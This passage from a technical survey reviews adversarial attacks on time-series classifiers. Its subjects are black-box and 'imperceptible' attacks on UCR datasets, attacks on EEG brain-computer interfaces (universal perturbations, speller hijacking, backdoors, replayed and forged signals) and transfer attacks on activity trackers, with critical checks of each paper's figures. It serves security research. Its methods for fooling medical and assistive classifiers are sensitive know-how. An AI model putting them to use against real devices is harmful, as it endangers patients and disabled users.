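Someone who can do that usually has an easier fraud available. Finlayson and colleagues, who take the threat seriously, wrote in 2019 that no adversarial attack had yet turned up in health care. They expected fraudsters to start by submitting another patient's data and to turn to adversarial perturbations later, once insurers start checking whose data they receive. Chen and colleagues make this argument for ECGs. Heartbeats are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer with earlier recordings could detect a swapped trace, while a small perturbation leaves the patient recognisable. The argument is sound but applies only where an insurer compares each trace with the patient's older ones and still lets a network make the diagnosis.

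Human review is the other obstacle to an attack. Jankelson recommended in 2020 that an expert read every ECG that serves a medical purpose, and the doctors in both studies read the altered traces correctly. With such a review, fooling the network achieves nothing unless the reader is complicit. Experts can't review the ECGs from millions of watches, however, and Jankelson worried most about those. The network's answer may be the only one a watch wearer gets, but it is also harder to see who would profit from making a stranger's watch wrong. Borderline cases offer a better opportunity for fraud. Finlayson and colleagues point out that experts often disagree about the correct diagnosis, so someone who manipulated only doubtful cases could defend each one to an auditor.

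They also propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the network. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of each recording at capture and stores it safely, so a file that is edited later no longer matches its fingerprint. This would expose every attack on stored recordings described here, smooth or jagged, but not Ono and colleagues' box, which alters the voltage before the device records it.

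## Later tests on the UCR archive with less access and less visible perturbations

Most of the attacks described so far needed the network's gradients, and outside the ECG studies they kept perturbations inconspicuous only by limiting their size. From 2022 on, some researchers using the UCR and UEA archives gave the attacker only the classifier's scores. Others added limits on smoothness, summary statistics or frequency, or used these in place of the size limit.

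### Estimating a gradient from scores

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, studied an attacker who can submit any series to a classifier and read its score for each class. Such an attacker can estimate one component of the gradient by raising a single value slightly and observing the loss:

∂L/∂xₜ ≈ ( L(x + η·eₜ) − L(x) ) / η

Here η is a small number, and eₜ is a series that is 1 at time step t and 0 everywhere else. If increasing the tenth value by 0.01 raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.503, the derivative there is about 0.3. Each value needs its own query, so a gesture recording with 315 time steps and three channels takes 945 queries for one step of the attack.

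Methods from image research, such as SPSA and AutoZOOM, save queries by changing all values at once in a random direction and averaging over many directions. Ding and colleagues argue that this fails on recurrent networks and transformers because these multiply their inputs together. Their example is the loss x₁·x₂, whose true gradient at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 is (5, 2). Moving along the direction (1, −1) changes the loss at a rate of 3, which gives the estimate (3, −3), and the second component has the wrong sign. Changing one value at a time gives the correct gradient.

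The error comes from using only one random direction for two values, not from the multiplication. The linear loss 5x₁ + 2x₂ has the same gradient, and the direction (1, −1) gives the same wrong estimate. Averaging in a second direction, (1, 1), corrects the estimate for both losses. With 945 values, many more directions are needed.

The researchers' measurements also count against their explanation. In gesture recordings, the random-direction estimates identified the 50 most influential positions with 76.4% accuracy for a recurrent network and 75.4% for a convolutional one. Yet SPSA, which uses these estimates, succeeded on 14.8% of the series against the recurrent network and 98.9% against the convolutional one.

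### Changing only a few time steps

The attacker in this study also had to evade a detector that used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal series and rebuild them. The detector flags any series that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. On the UWave gesture data, a perturbation needed an L2 norm below about 0.08 to escape detection. Adding an L2 constraint to the attack cut its success rate from 48.7% to 18.5%.

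Ding and colleagues therefore concentrated the change on a few positions:

minimise L(x + δ, target) + λ·‖δ‖₀, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is low when the classifier gives the target label, the second term penalises the number of changed values, and ε was 0.3 by default. The paper calculates that an L2 norm of 0.08 lets each value change by less than 0.0001 if the attacker changes the whole series, and by fifty times as much if the attacker changes one value in fifty. But the L2 norm squares the changes before adding them, so each value can actually change by about 0.0026 in the first case and about 0.018 in the second, which is about seven times as much.

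The attacker uses a tree search to find the positions. It divides the series into regions, raises all the values in one region together, and records how much the loss changes. It then splits the 20 regions with the largest effect into smaller ones and repeats the test, down to single time steps. The researchers give a formula for the number of queries rather than a measured count. With their settings, it gives roughly 330 queries per search, compared with 945 for testing every value. The search can miss influential positions when raising one value increases the loss and raising its neighbour decreases it equally, because the region containing both appears unimportant. Even so, the regional estimates identified the most influential positions with an accuracy of 81% to 88%.

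They tested the attack, called BlackTreeS, on three small datasets with 80 or 88 test series each. The table gives the results for UWave, where the attacker had to make the classifier predict one chosen label out of eight. BiRNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, CNN and TCN are convolutional, and DynamicConv represents the attention-based networks.

| Attack and access | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | DynamicConv | Detected, average |
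|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, gradients | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 59.8% |
| Substitute network, scores | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| AutoZOOM, scores | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS, scores | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 14.3% |

PGD also did poorly against the recurrent networks, even though it had the exact gradients, so poor gradient estimates can't be the main reason these networks were hard to attack. BlackTreeS beat PGD on all five networks with less information. Since an attacker who has the gradients can still run BlackTreeS, the PGD row reflects a weak or badly tuned attack, not the limit of white-box access. On BiRNN, BlackTreeS succeeded on 23 series and AutoZOOM on 16.

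The detection rates match whole numbers of series only if the researchers divided by all 88, including those on which the attack failed. A failed attack that stopped after a tiny change would then count as undetected, which makes BlackTreeS look harder to detect on the recurrent networks than it is. The CNN result doesn't have this problem because all 88 attacks succeeded, and the detector caught five of them. However, the results don't include the detector's false-alarm rate, and nobody retrained it to look for isolated changes.

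Choosing the positions at random lowered the average success rate across the five networks from 57.5% to 27.5% on UWave, from 70.3% to 50.3% on the Climate dataset, and from 93.8% to 82.3% on the Eye dataset. It also more than doubled detection rates on all three.

### A search that needs no gradient

The attack in *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (Liu and Luo, 2024) doesn't use gradients. It moves every value up or down by the full budget ε, at first in random directions, then redraws the directions on one stretch of the series at a time. It keeps the new version if that reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. As in other uses of simulated annealing, it sometimes keeps a worse version so that the search doesn't get stuck.

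The attacks targeted InceptionTime on four UCR datasets with perturbation budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and any wrong label counted as a success. On OSULeaf, 40.3% of attacks succeeded with the smallest budget, at an average of about 430 queries per success. On UWaveGestureLibraryAll and ChlorineConcentration, almost all attacks succeeded with a budget of 0.15, and more than half of the successful ones needed at most four queries.

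With only four queries, the attack barely searched, so its perturbations were close to pure random noise of ±0.15, and they still changed the label. This is close to the random-change control that the first archive-wide test lacked. It suggests that on some datasets InceptionTime fails under almost any jagged noise of this size, so a high success rate on those datasets is little evidence that the attack's search works well.

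Liu and Luo compare their 100% success rate on the gesture data with the rates Ding and colleagues obtained against a CNN, but Ding and colleagues' attacks had to produce a chosen label and Liu and Luo's did not. Liu and Luo also report 100% success with ε = 0.2 but only 97.6% with ε = 0.3. Every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3, so the classifier can't be more robust at the larger budget. The search missed successful perturbations at 0.3 because it only tries changes of the maximum allowed size.

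### Smooth perturbations on 128 datasets

Pialla and colleagues gave the attacker full access again and worked on appearance. They objected that BIM leaves a sawtooth pattern, which stands out on a smooth series. Their Smooth Gradient Method looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ·KL( f(x), f(x + r) ) + α·‖r‖₂ + λ·Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The second term keeps the perturbation small without setting a fixed budget, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring values. All three weights were normally 1. The version without the third term is called the Gradient Method.

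To compare the results, they measured the roughness of a series:

s(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ( xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁ )²

A straight line scores zero, whatever its slope. The sequence 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 adds (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.16 to the roughness sum. The penalty in the attack doesn't quite match this measure. A rise of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the penalty whether it happens in one jump or in twenty equal steps, but the jump adds 400 times as much to the roughness sum. The penalty therefore suppresses sawtooth patterns but allows an occasional square step.

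On the 128 UCR datasets with InceptionTime, the smooth attack changed labels about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. The plain version did better than the smooth one on almost every dataset. On Beef and Car, the number of successes fell as λ increased. The smooth attack worked especially poorly on datasets whose classes are very distinct or whose series are already smooth.

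The evidence that the smooth perturbations escape notice comes from plots that the researchers inspected and from a small FCN trained to separate altered series from originals. The FCN did worst on the smooth perturbations and reached almost 62% accuracy on BIM's, where guessing gives 50%. It therefore had trouble recognising even the sawtooth patterns that the researchers found obvious.

Pialla and colleagues also tested whether the altered series still belonged to their original classes, using 1-NN DTW in place of a human judge on about twenty datasets. On most of these datasets, it gave the majority of altered series the same label as before. On EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, it put every altered series into a single class, and they conclude that the true class had changed there. A mismatch of scale could also explain this result, since all three datasets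 joined the archive in 2018, when some series were added in raw units. 1-NN DTW is also a doubtful substitute for a human judge because Karim and colleagues' generator had fooled it.

### Hiding inside the original class

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argued that the smallest change isn't always the least conspicuous one. A series on the edge of its class may need only a tiny push to cross into another, but afterwards it looks like a member of neither. They proposed a "camouflage coefficient" for a series x′ that started in class i and that the network now puts in class j:

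C = ( ‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ )

Here mᵢ is the average of all test series in class i, and dᵢ is their average distance from it. Suppose an altered heartbeat lies at distance 2 from the average normal heartbeat and 4 from the average infarction, and dᵢ is 4 for both classes. Then C = (2/4) / (4/4) = 0.5. A value above 1 means the altered series is closer to the class the network now assigns, so the new label is hardly a mistake.

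The attack targets recurrent networks and starts from errors they already make. The attacker builds a simplified imitation of the network and looks for a test series that the imitation labels correctly but the network mislabels. The attacker then takes the nearest correctly labelled series of the same class and blends it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the label changes. Adding a little random noise then changes the label. The result lies between two genuine members of one class, so it tends to resemble that class.

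This requires the true labels, the network's output after every time step, and often its internal state. Wang and colleagues call this "gray-box" access. They give the missing gradients of recurrent networks as one reason for the method, but researchers train these networks with gradients, and the gradient-based attack PGD took only 0.13 seconds per series in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The table shows averages for LSTM networks on ten UCR datasets. The perturbation ratio is the size of the change relative to the dataset's range of values. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's predicted labels and moves along the boundary between classes. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had created the transferred series by using BIM to attack ResNet.

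| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation ratio | Camouflage coefficient | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 76.8% | 22.7% | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.2% | 3.9% | 0.89 | 12.3 |
| Transferred from ResNet | 19.5% | 7.7% | 1.20 | not reported |
| TSFool | 87.8% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 0.02 |

TSFool's lead in the first column comes largely from how successes were counted. The other attacks' figures fit a count of all the altered series that the network misclassified. An attack that reverses every prediction on a two-class dataset, as BIM seems to have done on Ham, therefore scores only the network's original accuracy. HopSkipJump's score exactly matched the LSTM's original accuracy on ECG200 (74%), GunPoint (93.3%) and ItalyPowerDemand (96.5%). TSFool can reach 100% because it starts only from series that the network classified correctly. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks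 on the same starting series, the best of them reached 84.3%, and one had a lower camouflage coefficient than TSFool.

The same way of counting makes the transferred perturbations look more effective than they were. On ECG200, the LSTM misclassified 27% of the perturbed series, but it had already misclassified 26% of the originals. On GunPoint, the figures were 8.7% and 6.7%. The perturbations transferred well to FCN, a close relative of ResNet, but on these two datasets they had almost no effect on the LSTM, a recurrent network.

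TSFool also attacks few series. The number of altered series it produced on each dataset is a multiple of 20, which suggests that it made 20 noisy copies of each blend. If so, the 140 altered series for ECG200 came from seven starting pairs, and the 60 for the dataset with the fewest came from three.

Sixty-five volunteers took part in two tests, each with seven questions about ECG200. In one, they saw an altered heartbeat plotted among the normal recordings and among the infarctions, and chose the group it fitted better. They picked the original class in 258 of 455 answers and the network's new class in 164, and the rest were neutral. For two of the seven heartbeats, a clear majority picked the new class. In the other test, volunteers judged that TSFool's heartbeat fitted the original class better than PGD's in 396 of 455 answers. Neither test measured whether anyone could tell that a heartbeat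 had been altered.

### Keeping the statistics or the warped shape

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, rejected size limits more radically. They found that on a dataset of human activities, many series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes moved a value by 1.5 or more. A perturbation of that size can carry a series all the way into another class. They required instead that certain statistics stay nearly the same:

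| Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x) | ≤ εᵢ for each statistic Sᵢ

The statistics were the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are, or kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are. None of them depends on the order of the values, so shuffling the 96 measurements of a heartbeat leaves them all unchanged but destroys the heartbeat's shape. One of the four is also redundant, because the square of the root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. That leaves three independent numbers per channel, which are not enough to guarantee that a series of up to 300 values keeps its class.

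The attack computes the altered series as a polynomial of the original:

x′ = a₀ + a₁·x + a₂·x²

Each time step has its own coefficients. Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomials can produce every series that adding a perturbation can, and say that they can produce more. For a single series they can't produce more, since any x′ is the original plus some difference. They can when the attacker uses the same coefficients for many series, because the a₁·x term makes the change depend on the input, while a universal perturbation that only adds a fixed sequence changes every series in the same way.

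Researchers computed attacks on a convolutional network and tested them on recurrent networks without querying those networks. Each attack had to produce a chosen label, and the results varied widely across nine datasets from several collections.

| Dataset | Success on LSTM | Success on GRU |
|---|---|---|
| CBF | 89% | 87% |
| Synthetic Control | 80% | 71% |
| CricketX | 58% | 56% |
| WISDM (phone motion) | 50% | 41% |
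| Chlorine Concentration | 39% | 49% |
| Character Trajectories | 5.7% | 5.5% |

A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler. The two highest rates were on datasets where BIM at ε = 0.1 had barely worked, even with full access to the network. An attack that transfers so well to a different kind of network has probably changed the series much more than BIM did. The researchers showed on a two-dimensional map that the altered series lie near the originals, but they did not ask anyone to look at the series themselves.

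*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, from the same group, takes order into account by limiting the dynamic time warping distance between the original and the altered series. Finding the best alignment at every step of an attack is slow. The method therefore fixes a random alignment path P, a list of which steps to match with which, and limits the distance along that path:

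DTW(x, x′) = smallest distance over all paths ≤ distance along P

The warping distance is the smallest distance over all paths, so capping the distance along any one path also caps the warping distance. Each new random path gives a new perturbation, while the best path would give only one. The diagonal path, which matches each step with itself, gives the ordinary step-by-step comparison. The constraint is weak because timing sometimes decides the class. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study read the rhythm from the intervals between peaks, and those intervals can change while the warping distance stays small.

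### Local changes at high frequency

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, combined a limit on place with a limit on frequency. A shapelet is the stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others. The attack follows the gradient at full strength inside the shapelet and at a tenth of that strength outside it. It then writes the perturbation p as a sum of waves and deletes the slowest quarter:

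‖p‖₂ ≤ ε, with wₖ = 0 for k < T/4

Here wₖ is the strength of wave k, and a higher k means a faster wave. The researchers tested three datasets (heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds) and three classifiers (TCN, InceptionTime and MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET). Averaged over the nine combinations, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for PGD and 81.0% for Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack. The researchers report that their attack reduced the perturbation's size by about 17.4%.

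Two details make these figures less reliable. The budget was 0.25, but the reported L2 norms run from about 5 to 24, which is too large for single perturbations if the budget limits the L2 norm. Also, MiniRocket keeps only the proportion of positive values in each filter's output, and the gradient of that proportion is zero almost everywhere. Gu and colleagues report gradient attacks on MiniRocket with success rates of up to 91.7% but don't explain which gradient the attacks followed.

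They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using heartbeats and InceptionTime. The success rate was 82.6% with the frequency limit and 82.5% without it, so excluding slow waves did not lower it. Swapping the shapelet for a random stretch of the same length lowered the success rate by only 0.7 points but raised the L2 figure from 13.25 to 15.28.

### What "imperceptible" means in each study

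| Study | A perturbation is inconspicuous if | Who or what judged | Price of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | it changes few values and an autoencoder can rebuild the series | A detector | With an L2 constraint, success fell from 48.7% to 18.5% |
| Pialla and colleagues | neighbouring values change together | The researchers, and a trained FCN | Lower success on almost all of 128 datasets |
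| Wang and colleagues | the series stays closer to its old class than to its new one | 65 volunteers, four anomaly detectors | Only series near an existing error are usable |
| Belkhouja and Doppa | the summary statistics stay the same | A two-dimensional map | Not measured |
| Gu and colleagues | it is local and contains no slow waves | Distance measures only | Almost none (82.5% without the frequency limit, 82.6% with it) |

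Pialla and colleagues and Gu and colleagues directly contradict each other about what makes a perturbation visible. Pialla's group considers rapid oscillation easy to notice and removes it. Gu's group considers oscillation hard to see and removes everything else, because a slow component shows up as a shift in level. Both objected to the same kind of FGSM or BIM trace, Pialla's group because of its sudden jumps and Gu's group because of its flat stretches.

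Neither group asked other people to judge visibility. The best evidence comes from Han and colleagues, whose clinicians found jagged changes to an ECG much easier to spot than smooth ones. This favours Pialla's smooth perturbations for ECGs, which are flat between beats. Visibility probably depends more on the background signal than on any general rule. Rapid jitter would be hard to see in a recording of speech sounds, as would slow drift in a sensor signal that already drifts.

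### Which perturbations and networks went with success

*Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* supplies the largest comparison, with 128 UCR datasets and five networks. The researchers started from SWAP, an attack that tries to exchange the network's highest and second-highest class probabilities. They then added a penalty on the slow components of the perturbation:

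loss = H(P, Q) + a · FFT⁻¹( FFT(r) · w )

H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network's output Q matches the swapped probabilities P. FFT splits the perturbation r into frequencies, and w is a weighting meant to penalize the low ones. The table gives success rates, with the mean L2 distance of the successful perturbations in brackets.

| Network | PGD | SWAP | SWAP, slow components penalised |
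|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 64.8% (1.33) | 73.6% (1.06) | 73.8% (0.74) |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% (1.37) | 72.6% (1.15) | 72.9% (0.65) |
| MACNN | 51.3% (0.70) | 58.0% (0.83) | 59.4% (0.49) |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% (0.66) | 90.7% (0.50) | 90.8% (0.32) |
| TS2V | 50.8% (1.28) | 65.1% (1.36) | 65.3% (0.86) |

The frequency penalty hardly changed the success rates, but it made the perturbations 30% to 44% smaller. Aiming for the runner-up class had a larger effect on success, raising the rate by 4 to 14 percentage points over PGD, which did not aim for that class.

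The researchers conclude that these networks rely on fast, local detail more than on the overall shape of a series. That would explain why requiring smoothness weakened Pialla's attack, while removing slow waves did not weaken Gu's. However, a penalty on slow components also shrinks the whole perturbation, so part of the reduction in size may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the frequencies it spared. A direct penalty on the L2 norm reduced the distance by only 12% on Inception, and on MACNN it lowered the success rate from 58.0% to 40.2%. The comparison remains only suggestive until both penalties are tested at a range of strengths.

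A preliminary experiment on InceptionTime is consistent with this. The researchers added a term based on the correlation between the original and altered series at different time lags. As they shifted the term's emphasis from short lags to long ones, the success rate, relative to the best on each dataset, gradually declined.

Their claim about the networks is weaker. They single out TS2V, which builds on a general-purpose representation of time series, as more resistant because it uses global information. TS2V did require the largest perturbations under SWAP, but both versions of SWAP succeeded least often against MACNN, a convolutional network with attention, and the successful perturbations against it were small. The five networks also differ in size, design and training, so comparing them can't show which property makes a network resistant. The success rate includes errors the networks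 made before the attack, so differences in ordinary accuracy affect the ranking too.

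## Brain-signal and body-motion classifiers

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recordings of brain activity into commands, for example to steer a wheelchair or type on a screen. Most BCIs use the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records dozens of channels from electrodes on the scalp. Because the user is waiting, the system classifies a second or two of signal at a time and acts on the result immediately. Activity trackers similarly cut accelerometer readings, which have far fewer channels, into short windows and label each one as walking, sitting or some other activity.

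### The first attacks on EEG networks

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three convolutional networks on three tasks. The networks were DeepCNN, ShallowCNN and EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 parameters. In the P300 task, six images flash in random order, and the network must detect from the second of EEG after each flash whether the image was the user's target. (A target typically evokes a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds later, hence the name.) In the ERN task, the network must identify whether the user has just received good or bad feedback. In the motor imagery task, it must identify whether the user is imagining moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue.

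The attacker in this study inserts a "jamming module" between the signal-cleaning step and the network, for instance in the headset's transmitter. The module runs FGSM, using the network's prediction in place of the true label. It moves every value by 0.1 in the first two tasks and by 0.05 in motor imagery. The paper's signal-to-noise ratios imply that these changes are about a tenth and a twentieth of the signal's standard deviation.

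The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Plain accuracy would be misleading for P300 because only one flash in six shows the target, so a network that always predicted "non-target" would be right 83% of the time. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on the first two tasks and 25% on motor imagery. For these results, Zhang and Wu trained and tested EEGNet on the same people.

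| Task | Unaltered | Random changes of the same size | White-box attack | Attack computed on another EEGNet | On DeepCNN | On ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 79.2% | 79.0% | 22.0% | 24.9% | 30.2% | 65.4% |
| ERN | 75.1% | 74.4% | 25.2% | 40.7% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| Motor imagery | 67.0% | 65.5% | 15.7% | 23.1% | 47.6% | 35.9% |

Random changes lowered accuracy by at most three points on any of the three networks, so the damage came from the perturbation's direction. On the two-class tasks, accuracy under attack was close to what reversing every prediction would give (20.8% and 24.9%), which suggests that EEGNet's robust accuracy was near zero.

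The last three columns give results for an attacker who has the training data but not the network, and trains a substitute. On P300, a second EEGNet was almost as good as the original, while ShallowCNN was a poor substitute. Zhang and Wu found that EEGNet's P300 perturbations were concentrated between 3 and 5 Hz, while ShallowCNN's were spread over the whole frequency range. But on motor imagery, ShallowCNN was a better substitute than DeepCNN, so an attacker couldn't have known in advance which design to pick.

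Zhang and Wu also simulated an attacker who buys the device, records their own brain signals and trains a substitute model on its outputs. The substitute was trained on data from one or two people, and the target on data from seven to fourteen others. When both were EEGNets, the attack reduced the target's balanced accuracy from 71.8% to 41.9% on P300 and from 76.1% to 32.9% on ERN. Using the wrong architecture weakened the attack more than having so little data. With ShallowCNN as the substitute, the target's balanced accuracy on ERN fell only to 70.1%.

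P300 systems often average the responses to several flashes, which cancels random noise. Averaging ten trials raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy to 96.8%, but it fell to 30.0% when the attacker perturbed each trial before averaging. The perturbations evidently pushed in similar directions, so averaging didn't cancel them.

### Attacking a signal that hasn't arrived yet

FGSM needs the complete trial to compute a perturbation. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* that once the attacker has the complete trial, it is too late to add anything to it. A jamming module could hold the data back for a second and release an altered copy, but that would delay every command.

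Liu and colleagues instead computed a universal perturbation, one fixed template for every trial, and added it from the moment a trial began. They searched for the template δ that minimises

average over trials of log p( ŷ | x + δ ), with every value of δ between −ξ and ξ

Here p is the probability the network assigns to its original answer ŷ, so lowering the average changes as many of the network's answers as possible. The older method, which builds the template by fooling the network on one trial after another, usually reduced accuracy less. The table gives balanced accuracy, again with training and test trials from the same people.

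| Task and network | Unaltered | Random noise | Template | Template with the same signal on every channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | 79% | 79% | 50% | 66% |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 75% | 74% | 51% | 72% |
| ERN, EEGNet | 73% | 64% | 50% | 58% |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | 61% | 48% | 25% | 37% |
| Motor imagery, DeepCNN | 50% | 47% | 26% | 51% |
| Motor imagery, ShallowCNN | 74% | 68% | 25% | 74% |

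The template reduced balanced accuracy to chance but no lower. On P300, EEGNet's ordinary accuracy fell to 17%, which is about the share of flashes that show the target, so the network was labeling almost every flash "target". This makes the BCI useless, but the user would soon notice that a wheelchair was carrying out only one command.

An attacker can choose which command the classifier outputs. When Liu and colleagues computed templates for a particular class, 83% to 100% of trials received that label, depending on the task and the network. These figures include trials that already had the label before the attack, which for some classes made up more than half of the trials.

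Templates also worked on new people. Liu and colleagues repeatedly left one person out, trained the network and the template on the others, and attacked the recordings of the person left out. EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery fell from 44% to 25%. The attacker still had the network's parameters in this test. When a template computed on EEGNet was used against a ShallowCNN trained on the same people, ShallowCNN's accuracy on motor imagery was 63%, only slightly below the 68% it had with noise.

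The budget ξ was 0.2, four times what Zhang and Wu allowed on motor imagery, and large enough for noise alone to lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that their templates also transfer to older classifiers that are not neural networks. For one of these, on motor imagery, noise lowered accuracy from 58% to 27%, and the templates lowered it about as much, to between 26% and 30%. The evidence for transfer is stronger at a budget of 0.05, where accuracy was 57% with noise and between 42% and 52% with the templates. On ERN, neither noise nor the templates had much effect on the older classifier.

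### Spellers and the problem of timing

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, used fixed templates to attack BCI spellers, which let people type without moving. These spellers extract features and classify them in separate steps, so the attack didn't require the target to be a neural network. In the P300 version, the rows and columns of a letter grid flash one after another while the user watches one letter. The speller picks the row and column that evoked the strongest response.

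The attacker adds a template that resembles this response just after the flashes of a different row and column. In an example from *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, the user is looking at a letter in the last row and third column. The attacker adds the template from 0 to 350 milliseconds and again from 700 to 1,050 milliseconds, timed to the flashes of the fifth row and second column, and the speller types Z. The template also overlaps the responses to other flashes, but it is not aligned with them and has little effect on them.

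Other spellers make each character flicker at its own frequency, which appears in the user's EEG when they look at that character. To make the speller output a different character, the attacker adds a template for that character's frequency to the EEG. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 trials covering 40 characters. In one trial, an almost invisible template made the speller output N instead of Y.

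The P300 attack works only if the attacker knows when the flashes occur. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) lists this as one of four practical obstacles. The other three are that a perturbation may work only on a particular trial, work only on particular channels, or require future values of the signal. Zhang and Wu's first attack had all four problems. Liu and colleagues made some progress on timing by adding smaller templates at 30 random places in each trial. These templates still worked, but they became less effective when they covered fewer channels or less time.

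The 2021 review names only one approach that overcomes all four obstacles. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* describes how the attacker adds recordings with a series of narrow pulses to the training data, so that the trained classifier assigns any signal with such pulses to the class the attacker chose. The pulses can begin at any time, but the attacker must be able to alter the training data. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later altered EEG signals with a filter instead of adding anything to them.

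### Forged, replayed and delayed signals

An attacker who can reach the incoming signal may not need a subtle perturbation. Tarkhani, Akkogiounoglou and colleagues (2026) tested much blunter attacks on complete BCI systems in *NERVE Attacks*. Forgery synthesises a plausible brain signal without any recording of the user. Replay captures a stretch of the user's EEG and sends it again over the headset's wireless link. Desynchronisation shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so the informative part falls outside the window the classifier examines.

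*Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), a co-author's account, describes the group's main demonstration, an attack on the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024. CYBATHLON is a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. In the game, the player moves a cursor, steers a wheelchair and operates an ice machine with a robotic arm. According to the account, the attackers took over all three tasks in about 8 seconds. They used plain replay, altered replay and forged signals. Replay requires access to the radio link, and the group found links without encryption or authentication. Forging a motor imagery signal used to take some knowledge of neuroscience, but language models now supply the necessary parameters.

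*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, also considers replay the easiest attack. It rates EEG as harder to forge than ECG because the attacker has to reproduce the relations between many channels, not just one waveform. But a forged signal only has to be realistic in the features that the classifier extracts.

A classifier that receives a replayed "turn left" signal and outputs "turn left" has classified it correctly. These takeovers work because the link accepts data it should reject, so they would also work against a classifier with perfect robust accuracy. Desynchronisation is closer to an adversarial perturbation, because the user produced the signal and the classifier gets it wrong. An L∞ budget is a poor measure of it, though, because even a short delay can change some values a lot. Madhavapeddy knows of no published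 protection against this kind of attack.

### Fooling somebody else's activity tracker

An attacker who owns one activity tracker may want to fool another, which can differ in its model, its training data, its maker or where people wear it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, measured how much of an attack's success survives each of these changes. They used accelerometer readings from three collections, cut into windows of 2.56 seconds:

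- UCI, with 30 people who carried a phone at the waist and performed six activities in a laboratory.
- MHEALTH, with 10 people and twelve activities, and sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle.
- Daily Log, with 7 people who wore a phone and a watch during their ordinary day.

All values were scaled between −1 and 1, and the budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The standard deviation of the scaled values can't exceed 1, so a budget of 0.5 is at least half a standard deviation, or five times the usual budget on the UCR archive.

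The table gives success rates on the target. The rows for models and datasets use BIM, and the rows for sensor positions give the range over five attacks and all budgets.

| Change from the attacker's classifier to the target | Budget | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacker's own network, UCI) | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Type of model, UCI | 0.5 | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| Type of model, Daily Log | 0.5 | 52–80% | 0–6% |
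| Wrist to chest | 0.1–0.9 | up to over 90% | up to 80% |
| Ankle to wrist | 0.1–0.9 | up to 98% | about 0% |
| Chest to ankle | 0.1–0.9 | 0–40% | about 0% |
| Daily Log to UCI | 0.1 | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Daily Log to UCI | 0.5 | 33.4% | 5.8% |
| UCI to MHEALTH | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| UCI to MHEALTH | 0.5 | 8.0% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also split each dataset by person and trained one network on each half. Untargeted attacks transferred well between the halves of UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log. Targeted attacks mostly failed to transfer, and on Daily Log they never succeeded.

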